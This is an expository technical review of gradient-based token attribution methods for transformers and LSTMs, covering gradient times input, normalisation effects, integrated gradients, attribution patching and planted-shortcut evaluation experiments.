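If a function is homogeneous of degree $k$, meaning that scaling all its inputs by a positive number $c$ scales its output by $c^k$, its gradient times input scores add up to $k$ times the output. The total therefore equals the output for a linear function without an offset, which has degree 1, but is twice the output for a product of two inputs, which has degree 2.

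If an input appears twice in a product, its gradient times input score is wrong even as an estimate of the leave-one-out effect. For $x_1^2 + 1.5\,x_2$ at (1, 1), the scores are 2 for $x_1$ and 1.5 for $x_2$. Removing $x_1$ lowers the output by 1 and removing $x_2$ lowers it by 1.5, so the scores put the two inputs in the wrong order.

Transformers, the type of network behind BERT and current language models, contain many such products. In the attention step, each position in the text takes a weighted average of vectors called values from other positions. To get the weights, the model multiplies a "query" from the position taking the average by a "key" from each other position, and a function called softmax turns the resulting attention scores into weights that add up to 1. Queries, keys and values all depend on the tokens. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware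 Backpropagation* (Edin, Christensen and colleagues, 2025) gives a numerical example with one input, $X = 3$. The query is $4X = 12$ and the key is $5X = 15$, so their product is 180, and setting $X$ to zero would change it by 180. Gradient times input gives 3 × (4 × 15 + 12 × 5) = 360, twice the actual change.

Gradient times input inflates the score of a token whose influence runs through several multiplications, compared with one whose influence takes a direct path through the transformer's additive connections. If every token's score were inflated by the same factor, the ranking would not change. One remedy is to divide the gradient by the number of factors wherever the network multiplies: query by key, attention weight by value, and gate by content in the feed-forward layers.

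### Layer normalisation

Layer normalisation subtracts the mean of a token's vector from each of its numbers and divides by their standard deviation. Multiplying the vector by any positive number therefore leaves the result unchanged, so the function is homogeneous of degree 0. By Euler's theorem, its gradient times input scores sum to zero whatever the output is.

A simplified normalisation shows how gradient times input can give wrong scores. Let $f = x_1 / \sqrt{x_1^2 + x_2^2}$. At (3, 4), the output is 0.6 and the gradient is (0.128, −0.096), so the scores are +0.384 and −0.384. Removing $x_1$ would lower the output by 0.6, and removing $x_2$ would raise it by 0.4. The scores have the right signs, but they are equal in size and sum to zero.

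In BERT, this problem arises before the first layer. The model adds a position vector and a segment vector to each word embedding, then normalises the sum. The score of that sum is therefore zero for every token, apart from the effect of a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. This means the word embedding's score is the combined score of the position and segment vectors with the sign reversed, which makes it a poor basis for judging what the word contributed. The experiments with planted words measure how much this harms the ranking.

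Ali, Schnake and colleagues (2022), in *XAI for Transformers*, followed the totals through a transformer layer by layer. They treat gradient times input as a case of layer-wise relevance propagation, a family of methods that start from the output and pass it back through the network, with the aim of keeping the total constant at every layer. For a normalisation layer with inputs $x_i$ and outputs $y_i$, they prove that the scores $\mathcal{R}$ satisfy

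$$\sum_i \mathcal{R}(x_i) = \Big(1 - \frac{\mathrm{Var}[x]}{\epsilon + \mathrm{Var}[x]}\Big) \sum_i \mathcal{R}(y_i)$$

where $\epsilon$ is the tiny constant. With a variance of 1 and $\epsilon = 0.00001$, about one part in 100,000 of the total survives. Ali and colleagues call this relevance collapse.

Attention breaks the total in another way, because a token affects the weighted average both through its own vector and through the weights. For inputs with a mean of zero, they show that the scores going into an attention step exceed those coming out by

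$$2 \sum_j \mathrm{Cov}_j(q, x)^{\top} \frac{\partial f}{\partial y_j}$$

Here $q$ stands for the attention scores, $x$ for the token vectors, and $y_j$ for the output at position $j$. The covariance is usually not zero because the model computes $q$ from $x$. As a result, some of the parallel attention units, called heads, get too much credit and others too little.

#### Freezing parts of the network

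Ali and colleagues correct both problems by treating the attention weights and the denominator of each layer normalisation as constants during the backward pass. Both operations become linear, and ordinary gradient times input on the modified network nearly preserves the total. The change takes a few lines of code and makes the calculation slightly faster.

A test on text started from a sentence of "unknown" tokens, restored the real words from the highest score to the lowest, and averaged the probability of the correct class along the way. On SST-2, a collection of sentences from film reviews, random order scored 0.664 and plain gradient times input 0.847. Freezing only the attention weights gave 0.855, freezing only the normalisation 0.907, and freezing both 0.908. On the longer IMDB reviews, freezing only the attention weights lowered the score slightly, from 0.920 to 0.911, while freezing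 both raised it to 0.939. Nearly all the gain on these two data sets came from the normalisation. Half-restored sentences are unlike anything in the training data, so these numbers are indirect evidence of a better ranking.

One of Ali and colleagues' example sentences again contains the name Eastwood. The name stood out in the last layer's attention weights, while the corrected scores gave it only a mild value and highlighted words like "best" and "virtues". Ali and colleagues find the corrected scores more reasonable, but this is a judgement of plausibility, since nobody knows how much the model relied on the name.

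Freezing can also hide an input's effect. In the example above, holding the denominator at 5 gives $x_1$ a score of 0.6 and $x_2$ a score of 0. The total is now correct, but removing $x_2$ would change the output from 0.6 to 1. Similarly, a word that acts only by redirecting attention gets a score of zero when the attention weights are held constant. "Not" might work partly like that. Edin and colleagues similarly object that ignoring the attention weights may discard crucial information.

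### The position of zero

Gradient times input scores each token relative to the zero vector, but nothing in a model's training makes that vector mean "no information". For example, the model $2x_1 + x_2$ with the input (1, 3) gives scores of 2 and 3, so $x_2$ ranks first. If we add 5 to both features of every input and change the model to $2z_1 + z_2 - 15$, where $z$ is the shifted input, the predictions and gradient stay the same. But the scores become 2 × 6 = 12 and 1 × 8 = 8, so $x_1$ ranks first.

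Kindermans and colleagues raised this objection in *The (Un)reliability of Saliency Methods* (2017), using image classifiers. For text, the equivalent is to add one fixed vector to every embedding in the vocabulary and have the first layer subtract it. The original and modified models would behave identically on every text, but gradient times input could rank their features differently. The gradient norm would be the same for both, since it isn't multiplied by the input.

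### Cancellation within a score

The dot product adds up several hundred products, one for each embedding dimension. Large positive and negative products can nearly cancel, so a modest error in one of them can make the score very wrong. Suppose a token has the embedding (1, 1) and the gradient (10, −9). The score is 10 − 9 = 1. In a linear model this is correct, because removing the token would change the output by 1. In a nonlinear model each product is an estimate. If the first is 10% too high, the true effect is about 0, and if it is 10% too low, the true effect is about 2.

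Some researchers avoid the cancellation by dropping the signs of the separate products. *GRAIL* (Pala, Toh and Poria, 2026) does this to train language models on mathematics problems. It scores each token of a worked solution by its influence on the final answer and gives higher-scoring tokens a stronger update during training. The score is the L2 norm of the products, which in the example is $\sqrt{10^2 + 9^2} \approx 13.5$. The products no longer cancel, but this method gives a high score to a token whose removal would barely change the output.

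The norm also depends on the choice of coordinates. Rotating the axes of the embedding space by 45 degrees, and the model's weights with them, changes the embedding to (1.41, 0) and the gradient to (0.71, −13.4). The products are then 1 and 0, so the norm falls from 13.5 to 1 although the model computes the same function. The dot product is 1 in both cases.

Pala and colleagues report that their method raised average accuracy across five models by 3.6 percentage points over training that weights all tokens equally. The gain suggests that the scores carry useful information, but it doesn't show whether they rank tokens correctly. The method also overrides some scores. For example, final-answer tokens often got low scores, so Pala and colleagues set their weights to the maximum by hand.

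### The same estimate inside a language model

Researchers who study the internal workings of language models use the same first-order estimate under the name attribution patching. They want to know which components, such as attention heads or single neurons, produce a behaviour. The direct test is activation patching: run the model on one prompt, replace a component's activation (the numbers it outputs) with the activation from a second prompt, and record the change in the output. With $a$ and $a'$ for the two activations, attribution patching replaces the rerun with

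$$(a' - a)\cdot \nabla_a f$$

If the component is a token's embedding and the replacement is zero, the estimate is gradient times input with the sign reversed. Rerunning the model with the replacement gives the true effect, so these studies can measure the estimate's error directly.

*AtP\** (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) tested a gradient-based estimate of each component's effect in Pythia language models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters. The estimate found most of the important components and beat every other fast method tested, but it missed some large effects.

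One reason is saturated attention. When only one key changes, softmax reduces to an S-shaped curve that is flat at both ends. Suppose a position's attention score is 6, which gives it a weight of 0.998, and the replacement lowers the score to −2, which gives a weight of 0.119. The weight falls by 0.88, but the slope at 6 is only 0.0025, so the linear estimate is a fall of 0.02, about 45 times too small. Kramár and colleagues fix this by recomputing the softmax exactly and applying the gradient only to what comes after it. Doing this for all queries and keys together adds less compute than two runs of the model.

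The other reason is that a component's direct effect on the output and its indirect effect through later layers can cancel. If the direct effect is +10 and the indirect effect is −9, the true total is 1. Estimating the indirect effect as −9.9, a 10% error, gives a total of 0.1. The remedy is to block the gradient through one later layer at a time, which disturbs the cancellation, and average the absolute values of the resulting estimates. This needs one backward pass per layer.

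The evidence for this explanation is incomplete. Kramár and colleagues highlight three neurons that the estimate missed and the remedy recovered. In two of them, the direct effect was 5.35 and 12.2 times as large as the total effect, compared with a median of 0.77 for neurons that have a direct effect. The third had no direct effect, so the estimate must have missed it for a different reason. The remedy also helped less when they averaged over many prompts, because this kind of cancellation tends to depend on the prompt.

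Kramár and colleagues use the estimate only to decide which components to check first, then measure the true effect of the top candidates by activation patching. This check exposes components that the estimate ranked too high, so those errors do little harm. People who read the top ten words of a gradient-times-input ranking usually skip the check, so false entries stay on the list. Checking words takes little compute, because a prompt of 1,024 tokens has only 1,024 tokens to remove, compared with 2.7 billion neuron activations in Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters.

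#### Redundant evidence

Like leave-one-out, the gradient can miss tokens that provide the same information. Edin and colleagues trace one form of this to softmax. Let $s_j$ be the attention weight of position $j$ and $g_j$ the gradient of the output with respect to that weight. The gradient with respect to the attention score $a_j$ is then

$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial a_j} = s_j \sum_{k \neq j} s_k\,(g_j - g_k)$$

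If all the positions with large weights hold the same information, the differences $g_j - g_k$ are zero and so is the gradient. For example, three positions might have attention weights of 0.5, 0.5 and 0 and values of 1, 1 and 0. Suppressing either of the first two positions moves its weight to the other, so the output stays at 1, but suppressing both changes the output.

Edin and colleagues call this self-repair. Earlier work, such as *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024), had found other forms of it, including one through layer normalisation. Their method, GIM, spreads the attention weights more evenly during the backward pass so that the gradient doesn't vanish. They developed this softmax adjustment empirically, to approximate the effect of removing several positions together. GIM also freezes the normalisation and divides by the number of factors. They report that it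 beat other gradient-based methods at scoring input tokens across seven language models and six data sets.

#### How well the corrections work in current models

Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025), in *RelP*, replaced the gradient in attribution patching with a set of propagation rules that includes the two from Ali and colleagues. The other rules treat part of each activation function as constant and split the credit for a product equally between its two factors. They tested eight models on sentences such as "When Michael and Jessica went to the bar, Michael gave a drink to", which the model should continue with "Jessica". For the feed-forward layers of GPT-2 Large, the correlation with activation patching was 0.006 with the gradient and 0.956 with the new rules. The gains were largest for the feed-forward layers and for the running sum that connects the layers. Both versions require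 the same amount of computation. The comparison used only 100 prompt pairs from a few templates.

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, argue that fixes at a single component miss most of the error. They compared the curvature of the component's own activation function with the curvature of the whole network after it. The second was 2 to 66 times as large, and the two were almost uncorrelated (0.04). Correcting the estimate with the local curvature made it far worse than no correction. Their own method adds the second-order term for the whole network:

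$$\nabla_a f\cdot\delta + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^{\top} H \delta, \qquad \delta = a' - a$$

This takes one more backward pass. For large changes, they split the path from $a$ to $a'$ into several steps and correct each one. The table gives their error for the five attention heads with the largest true effects in each test, as a percentage of the range of true effects. The "names" task uses sentences like the one about Michael and Jessica, and the "facts" task tests factual recall.

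| Model and task | Plain estimate | One-step correction | Five-step correction | Integrated gradients (10 steps) | GIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, names | 18.1 | 12.0 | 3.0 | 3.3 | 54.7 |
| Pythia 410M, names | 22.3 | 47.5 | 18.0 | 17.3 | 34.1 |
| Gemma-2 2B, facts | 51.7 | 43.2 | 40.7 | 40.6 | 77.7 |
| Llama-3.1 8B, names | 19.8 | 8.4 | 3.5 | too costly | 30.6 |
| Llama-3.1 8B, facts | 53.2 | 50.5 | 48.7 | too costly | 71.4 |

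The correction works very well on some tasks and hardly at all on others. On factual recall, errors of 40 to 50% remain even with five steps, and integrated gradients did no better where Zhang and Wang could run it. In Pythia, a single step overshot and doubled the error. A second-order term also adds nothing under complete saturation, such as on the flat part of $1 - \max(0, 1 - x)$, because the first and second derivatives are both zero there.

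These errors can change rankings. Zhang and Wang describe one attention head in GPT-2 that ranks 7th by its true effect but 27th by the plain estimate, and 12th after the correction. They also propose a warning score, the size of the second-order term divided by the size of the plain estimate. In a test on Pythia, a threshold of 0.3 caught 89% of the estimates that were off by more than half. But it flagged 40% of all components, and only 36% of those had errors that large, so the score is more useful for choosing which estimates to check than which to discard.

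GIM did worse than the plain estimate on 12 of 13 tasks in this comparison. This differs from the results of Edin and colleagues, but the two studies measure different things. Zhang and Wang patch one head at a time, while GIM is meant to estimate the effect of removing several components together, so its scores should differ from the effects of single removals wherever components can replace each other. Ranking words also requires choosing between single and joint removal. If a review contains "dreadful" twice, a ranking by single removals may put both occurrences near the bottom, while a ranking by joint removal puts them near the top.

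Some newer methods for scoring input tokens no longer try to keep the total constant. *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (Jantsch, Koh and colleagues, 2026) freezes the normalisation and divides the credit between the factors of each product, but it uses an approximation of softmax that changes the total, because this gives more stable results. The method did best overall in the paper's own masking tests on Llama-3.1 8B, where plain gradient times input barely beat a random order on two of three data sets. A correct total is a weak test of a ranking, since giving every token an equal share of the output would pass it.

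### What integrated gradients repairs

Integrated gradients replaces the slope at the text with the average slope on the way there from a baseline $b$. By the chain rule and the fundamental theorem of calculus, the change in output is exactly

$$f(x) - f(b) = \sum_i (x_i - b_i)\cdot \int_0^1 \nabla_{x_i} f\big(b + t\,(x-b)\big)\,dt$$

so the scores add up to the true difference for any smooth function, provided that the program takes enough steps. For the saturated function at $x = 2$ with a baseline of 0, the slope is 1 on the first half of the path and 0 on the second. The average is 0.5 and the score is 0.5 × 2 = 1, which is correct. For $x_1 x_2$ at (1, 1), the slope for each input rises steadily from 0 to 1 along the path, so each input scores 0.5 and the total is 1.

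If a function is homogeneous of degree $k > 0$ and the baseline is zero, integrated gradients and gradient times input rank features the same way. The gradient at $tx$ is $t^{k-1}$ times the gradient at $x$, and $t^{k-1}$ averages $1/k$ along the path, so integrated gradients equals gradient times input divided by $k$. Dividing by $k$ makes the scores sum to the function's output. The ranking can change only if the function mixes parts of different degree or has offsets. For example, for $x_1^2 + 1.5\,x_2$ at (1, 1), gradient times input gives scores of 2 and 1.5, while integrated gradients gives 1 and 1.5, which match the effects of removing each feature.

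How credit is divided among inputs is still partly a convention. For $x_1^2 x_2$ at (1, 1) with a baseline of zero, integrated gradients gives two thirds of the credit to $x_1$ and one third to $x_2$. SHAP gives each input half, because setting either one to zero makes the output zero. Under both methods, the scores add up to the function's output of 1.

#### The baseline

A baseline can keep the scores from depending on the position of zero, because the formula uses only the difference $x_i - b_i$. If all embeddings shift by a constant vector, the embedding of a mask token shifts with them, so the differences and the scores stay the same. A baseline of zeros does not shift, so the scores depend on the position of zero again.

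A zero baseline can also give badly wrong scores when a model uses normalisation. In the example $x_1/\sqrt{x_1^2 + x_2^2}$, the output is 0.6 everywhere on the straight line from (0, 0) to (3, 4) except at the origin, where it is undefined. The slopes grow without limit near the origin, so the scores grow as more steps are used. The formula from the first section gives scores of about +1.7 and −1.7 with 50 steps, and about +2.6 and −2.6 with 500 steps, although the output never exceeds 1. In a real network, the tiny constant in the denominator stops this growth, but only with very fine steps. A baseline of (0, 5), where the output is 0, gives scores of about 0.54 and 0.06, which add up to the correct 0.6.

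BERT would have this problem if a program shrank the sum of the word, position and segment vectors to zero. Shrinking only the word vector avoids it, because the other two vectors keep the sum away from zero. Two programs can therefore compute quite different things even if both are described as integrated gradients with a zero baseline.

#### Points that are not text

Every point on the integrated gradients path except the last is a mixture of the baseline and the real text. The point halfway between the embeddings of a mask token and "tedious", for example, does not correspond to any word in the vocabulary. With 50 steps, 49 of the 50 gradients in the average come from such points. The model was never trained on anything like them, so its behaviour there can be arbitrary, and a large gradient at one of these points counts as much as the gradient at the real text. SHAP has a similar weakness,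 since it evaluates the model on feature combinations that never occur.

The usual check compares the sum of the scores with $f(x) - f(b)$. A large gap means the program took too few steps, but a small gap is no evidence that the baseline was a good choice or that the points on the path were harmless, because the formula holds for every baseline and every smooth function. The toy classifier's scores add up exactly with either baseline, although the two baselines give different rankings.

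## Experiments where the important words are known in advance

Nobody knows which words an ordinary model relied on, but a researcher can train a model for which an important word is known in advance. If a made-up token determines the label of some training texts, the model will learn to rely on that token, and a faithful attribution method should rank it first. Bastings and colleagues used this idea to test attribution methods.

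### Planting a shortcut

They started with a set of labelled texts and a rule for the model to learn. In the simplest rule, the token "#0" means label 0 and "#1" means label 1. Neither token occurs in the original texts, so no example contradicts the rule. They then picked texts at random, chose a label at random for each one and inserted the matching token at a random position. "A tedious but moving film" might become "a tedious but #1 moving film" with label 1, whatever its label was before. They added these altered copies to the originals, which made the training data 20% larger, and trained a model on the mixture.

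Tests show that the model relies on the planted tokens. In one test set, every text contains a shortcut that determines its label. Models trained on the mixture got at least 99.7% of these texts right in every setting, and usually 100%. Models trained only on the original data got 50%, which is chance, so nothing else in these texts predicts the label. Learning the shortcut lowered accuracy on the unaltered test texts by at most 0.6 percentage points.

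Bastings and colleagues used three rules:

- **Single token:** "#0" or "#1" gives the label.
- **Token in context:** "#0" or "#1" gives the label only if a certain third token is also in the text.
- **Ordered pair:** the text contains both "#0" and "#1", and whichever comes first gives the label.

The two-token rules imitate shortcuts such as "3 out of 10" in a film review, where "3" means little on its own and word order matters. For these rules, the researchers also inserted single shortcut tokens into some ordinary texts without changing the labels, so that the model couldn't treat every unusual token as a signal.

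The texts came from SST2 (film-review sentences of about 20 tokens), IMDB (film reviews about ten times as long) and a set of Wikipedia comments, 9% of them labelled toxic. Combining three rules with these three data sets gave nine settings. The models were BERT and an LSTM, an older type of network that reads a text word by word and keeps a memory of what it has read.

They scored each method in two ways. Precision at $k$, where $k$ is the number of tokens in the shortcut, is the share of the planted tokens that made the top $k$:

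$$\text{precision@}k = \frac{|\,\text{top-}k \cap \text{planted tokens}\,|}{k}$$

A method's rank on a text is the position of the lowest-ranked planted token in its list, so the best possible value is 1 for a single token and 2 for a pair. If a method ranks one token of a pair 1st and the other 14th, its precision on that text is 0.5 and its rank is 14. The reported precision and mean rank are averages over the test texts.

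### Results for BERT and the LSTM

The table gives precision for the gradient norm (L2), gradient times input, integrated gradients and LIME. For integrated gradients, it uses the baseline with the highest average for each model, which is the mask token for BERT and zero for the LSTM. LIME used 3,000 copies of each text, with some words replaced by the unknown-word token.

| Setting | BERT: norm | BERT: grad. × input | BERT: int. grad. | BERT: LIME | LSTM: norm | LSTM: grad. × input | LSTM: int. grad. | LSTM: LIME |
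|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST2, single | 0.99 | 0.29 | 0.71 | 0.98 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| SST2, context | 0.99 | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.88 | 0.50 | 0.76 | 0.72 | 0.84 |
| SST2, pair | 1.00 | 0.31 | 0.71 | 0.77 | 0.51 | 0.92 | 0.83 | 0.85 |
| IMDB, single | 0.99 | 0.59 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| IMDB, context | 0.87 | 0.35 | 0.62 | 0.77 | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.67 | 0.66 |
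| IMDB, pair | 0.96 | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.71 | 0.52 | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Toxicity, single | 0.99 | 0.41 | 0.69 | 1.00 | 0.37 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Toxicity, context | 0.99 | 0.43 | 0.50 | 0.59 | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.95 | 0.85 |
| Toxicity, pair | 1.00 | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.78 | 0.56 | 0.88 | 0.95 | 0.66 |

On BERT, the gradient norm scored 0.99 or more in seven of the nine settings, and its lowest score was 0.87. On the LSTM, it scored between 0.50 and 0.56 in all six two-token settings, which suggests that it usually found one of the two tokens and missed the other. Bastings and colleagues suspect that BERT's residual connections, which add each layer's input to its output, make its gradients less noisy.

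Gradient times input did the reverse, finding the single token every time on the LSTM but reaching a precision of 0.29 to 0.59 on BERT. Its success on this easiest rule didn't carry over to harder ones. With a token in context in IMDB reviews, its precision on the LSTM fell to 0.35, and a reader would have had to read 212 tokens on average to find both planted tokens.

### Large scores with the wrong sign

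In SST2 texts with a single planted token, gradient times input on BERT ranked that token first 29% of the time, yet the token's mean rank was 17. Its mean rank in the other 71% of texts must therefore have been (17 − 0.29) / 0.71 ≈ 23.5. These texts have only a little over 20 tokens, so when the method didn't rank the planted token first, it usually ranked it at or near the bottom.

The same calculation for IMDB gives the planted token a mean rank of about 257 in the texts where the method missed it. A random ranking of the LSTM's tokens had a mean rank of 120, which implies about 240 tokens per review. The reviews are somewhat longer for BERT because it splits more words, so the planted token was near the bottom here too. The pattern is less clear for the Wikipedia comments.

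Bastings and colleagues sorted tokens by signed score, starting with those that most supported the prediction. A token at the bottom of the list has a large negative score, so gradient times input seems to have often given the planted token a large score with the wrong sign. If so, sorting by absolute value would have found it far more often, but they don't report that ranking. The comparison is also uneven, because a signed method has to get both the size and the sign right, while the gradient norm only has to get the size right.

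Averaging the gradient's dimensions instead of taking a norm probably fails for a similar reason. A token with a large gradient can have a large positive or negative average, depending on which components dominate, and this has little to do with whether the token supports the prediction. The averaging method's precision on BERT was between 0.34 and 0.46 in all nine settings.

### Why a zero baseline made no difference on BERT

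On BERT, integrated gradients with a zero baseline matched the precision of gradient times input to two decimal places in all nine settings, whether it used 100 or 1,000 steps. The mean ranks differed by at most one place. Bastings and colleagues report this match but don't explain it.

Layer normalisation may be the cause. Suppose the output stays the same when all the embeddings are multiplied by the same positive number. Halving the embeddings then doubles the gradient, and at step $k$ of $m$ the gradient is $m/k$ times the gradient at the real text. The formula for integrated gradients becomes

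$$x_i \cdot \frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m}\frac{m}{k}\,\nabla_{x_i} f(x) = \Big(1 + \tfrac{1}{2} + \dots + \tfrac{1}{m}\Big)\,\nabla_{x_i} f(x)\cdot x_i$$

The factor in brackets is about 5.2 for 100 steps and 7.5 for 1,000. It is the same for every token, so both methods rank the tokens identically.

Other results fit this explanation. If the output is constant along the path, explaining the probability instead of the logit shouldn't change the ranking, and with a zero baseline it didn't change the precision in any setting. With a mask-token baseline, the same switch lowered precision on SST2 with a single token from 0.71 to 0.48. The two methods differed on the LSTM, which doesn't normalise its embeddings, for example 0.35 against 0.67 on IMDB with a token in context.

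The explanation depends on which vector the study took gradients with respect to. Rescaling the sum of BERT's word, position and segment vectors leaves the output unchanged, but rescaling only the word embedding changes it. Bastings and colleagues call $x_i$ the token's embedding but don't specify whether it is this sum or the word embedding alone.

If they used the sum, every token's gradient times input score would be zero by Euler's theorem, and the ranking would depend only on rounding errors and the tiny constant in the denominator. Rounding errors tend to be larger for tokens with large gradients and can have either sign, which fits planted tokens ranking at the top or the bottom. But integrated gradients makes new rounding errors at each step, so rounding alone would probably not give matching precision in nine settings. The effects of the constant would match, but they may be smaller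 than the rounding errors.

Scale invariance fits most of the evidence but is not an established cause. Printing the raw scores would be a simple test, because they should be tiny compared with the logit if this explanation is correct.

### Baselines, mask tokens and a disputed 12%

Using a mask token instead of zero as the baseline raised the precision of integrated gradients on BERT in seven settings and left it unchanged in two. A padding token, which normally fills out short texts, was a less reliable baseline. On SST2, it did better than the mask token with a single token (0.79 against 0.71) but much worse with an ordered pair (0.14 against 0.71). Using 1,000 integration steps instead of 100 made almost no difference when the logit was the output being explained.

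LIME was the second-best method on BERT, but its precision also depended on its settings. On SST2 with a token in context and 3,000 damaged copies, its precision was 0.88 when the unknown-word token replaced the missing words, 0.62 when the mask token did, and 0.63 when the words were deleted. Bastings and colleagues suggest this is because BERT sees the unknown-word token, but not the mask token, while it trains on the task. On the Wikipedia comments with a single token, using only 100 copies lowered precision from 1.00 to 0.67.

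The way a method reduces gradients to one score per token can make it look useless. *Combining Feature and Instance Attribution to Detect Artifacts* (Pezeshkpour, Singh and colleagues, 2021) also used attribution to search for shortcuts. According to Bastings and colleagues, gradients and integrated gradients found single planted tokens in SST2 only 12–13% of the time in that paper because it averaged their dimensions. This is probably only part of the reason, since Bastings and colleagues' own averaged gradients reached 0.41 on such a test.

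Pezeshkpour and colleagues also tested a naturally occurring shortcut, the numerical ratings in some IMDB reviews. Reversing the rating (from 1 to 9, for example) flipped BERT's prediction in 34% of their test reviews. Gradients ranked a number from 1 to 10 among the top five tokens in 64% of reviews, and integrated gradients did so in 78%, compared with 1.7% for a random ranking. The correct ranking is less certain here than with planted tokens. If reversing the rating doesn't flip the prediction, the model may have relied mostly on the rest of the review, and leaving the number out of the top five may be correct.

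Nine graduate students then examined attributions for misclassified reviews from models trained on planted adjectives, first names or pronouns. With integrated gradients, they identified the planted words 31.6% of the time. The study was small, and its results depend on the students' skill as well as the quality of the scores, but it suggests that finding a shortcut from a few highlighted reviews is hard even for people who know the field.

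### Planted numbers and planted articles

Arithmetic tasks allow a stricter test because the exact score each input should get is known. In *Evaluating Recurrent Neural Network Explanations*, Arras, Osman and colleagues (2019) trained 50 tiny LSTMs to add two numbers hidden among distractors in a sequence, and 50 more to subtract them. In subtraction, a correct method should give the first number a score equal to its value, the second its value with the sign reversed, and the distractors zero.

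Gradient times input passed both tests. In subtraction, its scores had a correlation of 0.98 with the first number and −0.99 with the second, and those two entries received 98% of the total attribution. Leave-one-out passed the addition test, but in subtraction it gave the two relevant entries only 25% of the total. Arras and colleagues think this is because the network had always seen two numbers in training, so a sequence with one missing was unfamiliar.

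Passing the addition and subtraction test is weak evidence that a method works on text, because both operations are linear and gradient times input is exact for linear functions. Arras and colleagues found that gradient times input was clearly less accurate than leave-one-out in a word-removal test on an LSTM trained to judge film reviews. Their follow-up, *Explaining and Interpreting LSTMs* (2019), cautions that a method that passes the subtraction test may still be unsuitable for a complex task. One version of layer-wise relevance propagation passed when the LSTM had a single memory cell but did worse when it had more.

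Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, found a flaw in some earlier tests that used planted signals. In one, the background of each photograph always matched the animal in it, and the background was supposed to be the correct attribution. But a model trained on those photographs could reach high accuracy from the animal alone, the background alone, or both, so a method that highlighted the animal might have been right. They instead assign the labels at random before planting the signal, so that only the signal predicts them. The labels in Bastings and colleagues' altered texts are also predictable only from the planted signal, which is why models trained on the original data got 50% on those texts.

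Zhou and colleagues also warn that a model can use the absence of a planted mark as evidence. If only one class has a watermark, a missing watermark indicates the other class. This is less of a problem in the experiments by Bastings and colleagues, where a favourable review with "#0" gets label 0 but an ordinary favourable review keeps label 1. Neither review contains "#1", so the model can't tell them apart from its absence alone.

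Zhou and colleagues gave 12,000 beer reviews random labels and changed every "a", "an" and "the" to "the" in one class and "a" in the other. An LSTM with an attention layer reached over 97% accuracy, which it could only do by using the articles. Many researchers had used attention weights as importance scores, but the articles received only 8.6% of the attention, slightly more than their 7.9% share of the words. If the weights measured importance, the articles should have received nearly all of it.

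In a harder version, only the articles in the first half of each review matched the label. Those in the second half were all "a" or all "the" at random. In one model, attention went only to the articles in the first half. Zhou and colleagues then trained ten more models, but across all 11, the first-half articles received 15.9% of the attention on average, with a standard deviation of 25.7 points. All 11 models were over 97% accurate.

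Bastings and colleagues' numbers come from one training run per setting, which is a reason for caution. The gradient norm's result on BERT is consistent across nine separately trained models, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. But small differences, such as 0.77 against 0.78 for LIME with two different replacement tokens, may disappear if the models are retrained.

### Language models

Results for BERT may not hold for current language models, just as results for the LSTM did not hold for BERT. Current models are far larger, and each of their tokens can draw only on the tokens before it, while a token in BERT can draw on the whole text.

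*Short-circuiting Shortcuts* (Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens, 2025) describes the closest test on a model of this type. The test used GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, and IMDB reviews with real actors' names planted in them, so that one name occurred only in favourable reviews and another only in unfavourable ones. A real name is closer to the "eastwood" problem than an invented token is. When about 72 of roughly 25,000 reviews contained the planted names, swapping in the name with the opposite association lowered accuracy by 33 percentage points in one set of models. When the names appeared in 1% of the training data, they determined nearly every prediction.

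Eshuijs and colleagues then scored 1,000 favourable reviews twice, once with the name associated with unfavourable reviews and once with a random name, and measured how well each method's scores separated the two. LIME and their own method, which traces the output of selected attention heads back to the tokens, did better than integrated gradients at every shortcut frequency. Their method had the clearest gap between the two kinds of name, but it was also the only one designed with this shortcut in mind, and they say that it needs testing on other shortcuts.

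The test doesn't settle which method to use for ranking. It only compares the scores of two names in the same review, so a shortcut name could score higher than a random name and still be outside the top ten words. Eshuijs and colleagues took absolute values, which removes the direction of the effect. They also left out the gradient norm and gradient times input, so they didn't test the best method on BERT.

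Newer comparisons cover larger models, but the important words aren't known in advance. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) tests methods on six language models, and *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) tests them on Llama. Both measure how the output changes when tokens are hidden. Nobody seems to have repeated the full planted-token test on a current language model.

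### Artificial tokens and missing directions

Planted tokens are easier to find than most real shortcuts. "#0" and "#1" occur nowhere else, they always decide the label, and one training text in six contains a planted rule. Bastings and colleagues chose new tokens partly because this makes them more significant to the model. A real shortcut competes with other evidence, so the name "eastwood" might add only a little to the favourable logit in a review that also contains "superb", and a method that always finds "#0" could still miss it. A method's failure on planted tokens is therefore more informative than its success.

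The test also checks only the planted tokens. A method could put "#0" first and order the remaining 200 words of a review at random without lowering its precision. Someone who reads the top ten words of a ranking also needs the other nine to be right.

Planted tokens also can't be used to distinguish sensitivity from contribution. Changing "#0" to "#1" flips the label, so the output is sensitive to the token, and the token also contributes strongly to the prediction. The gradient norm measures only sensitivity, which may not match contribution for ordinary words. A score of 0.99 on planted tokens is therefore no evidence that the norm ranks ordinary words by their contribution.

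The gradient norm also doesn't show whether a token raises or lowers the model's output. If it ranks "eastwood" first, the prediction is sensitive to the name, but the name could make a favourable verdict either more or less likely. On BERT, it is reasonable to use the gradient norm to choose a short list of tokens, then remove or replace each one and see whether the logit rises or falls.

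## Experiments that mask the top-ranked words

Experiments with planted tokens only test whether a method finds those tokens. To test a ranking of ordinary words, researchers hide the top-ranked words and measure how much worse the model does. If those words were important, hiding them should reduce performance more than hiding the same number of random words. This test doesn't require anyone to know the important words in advance. Samek and colleagues introduced it for image classifiers in 2017.

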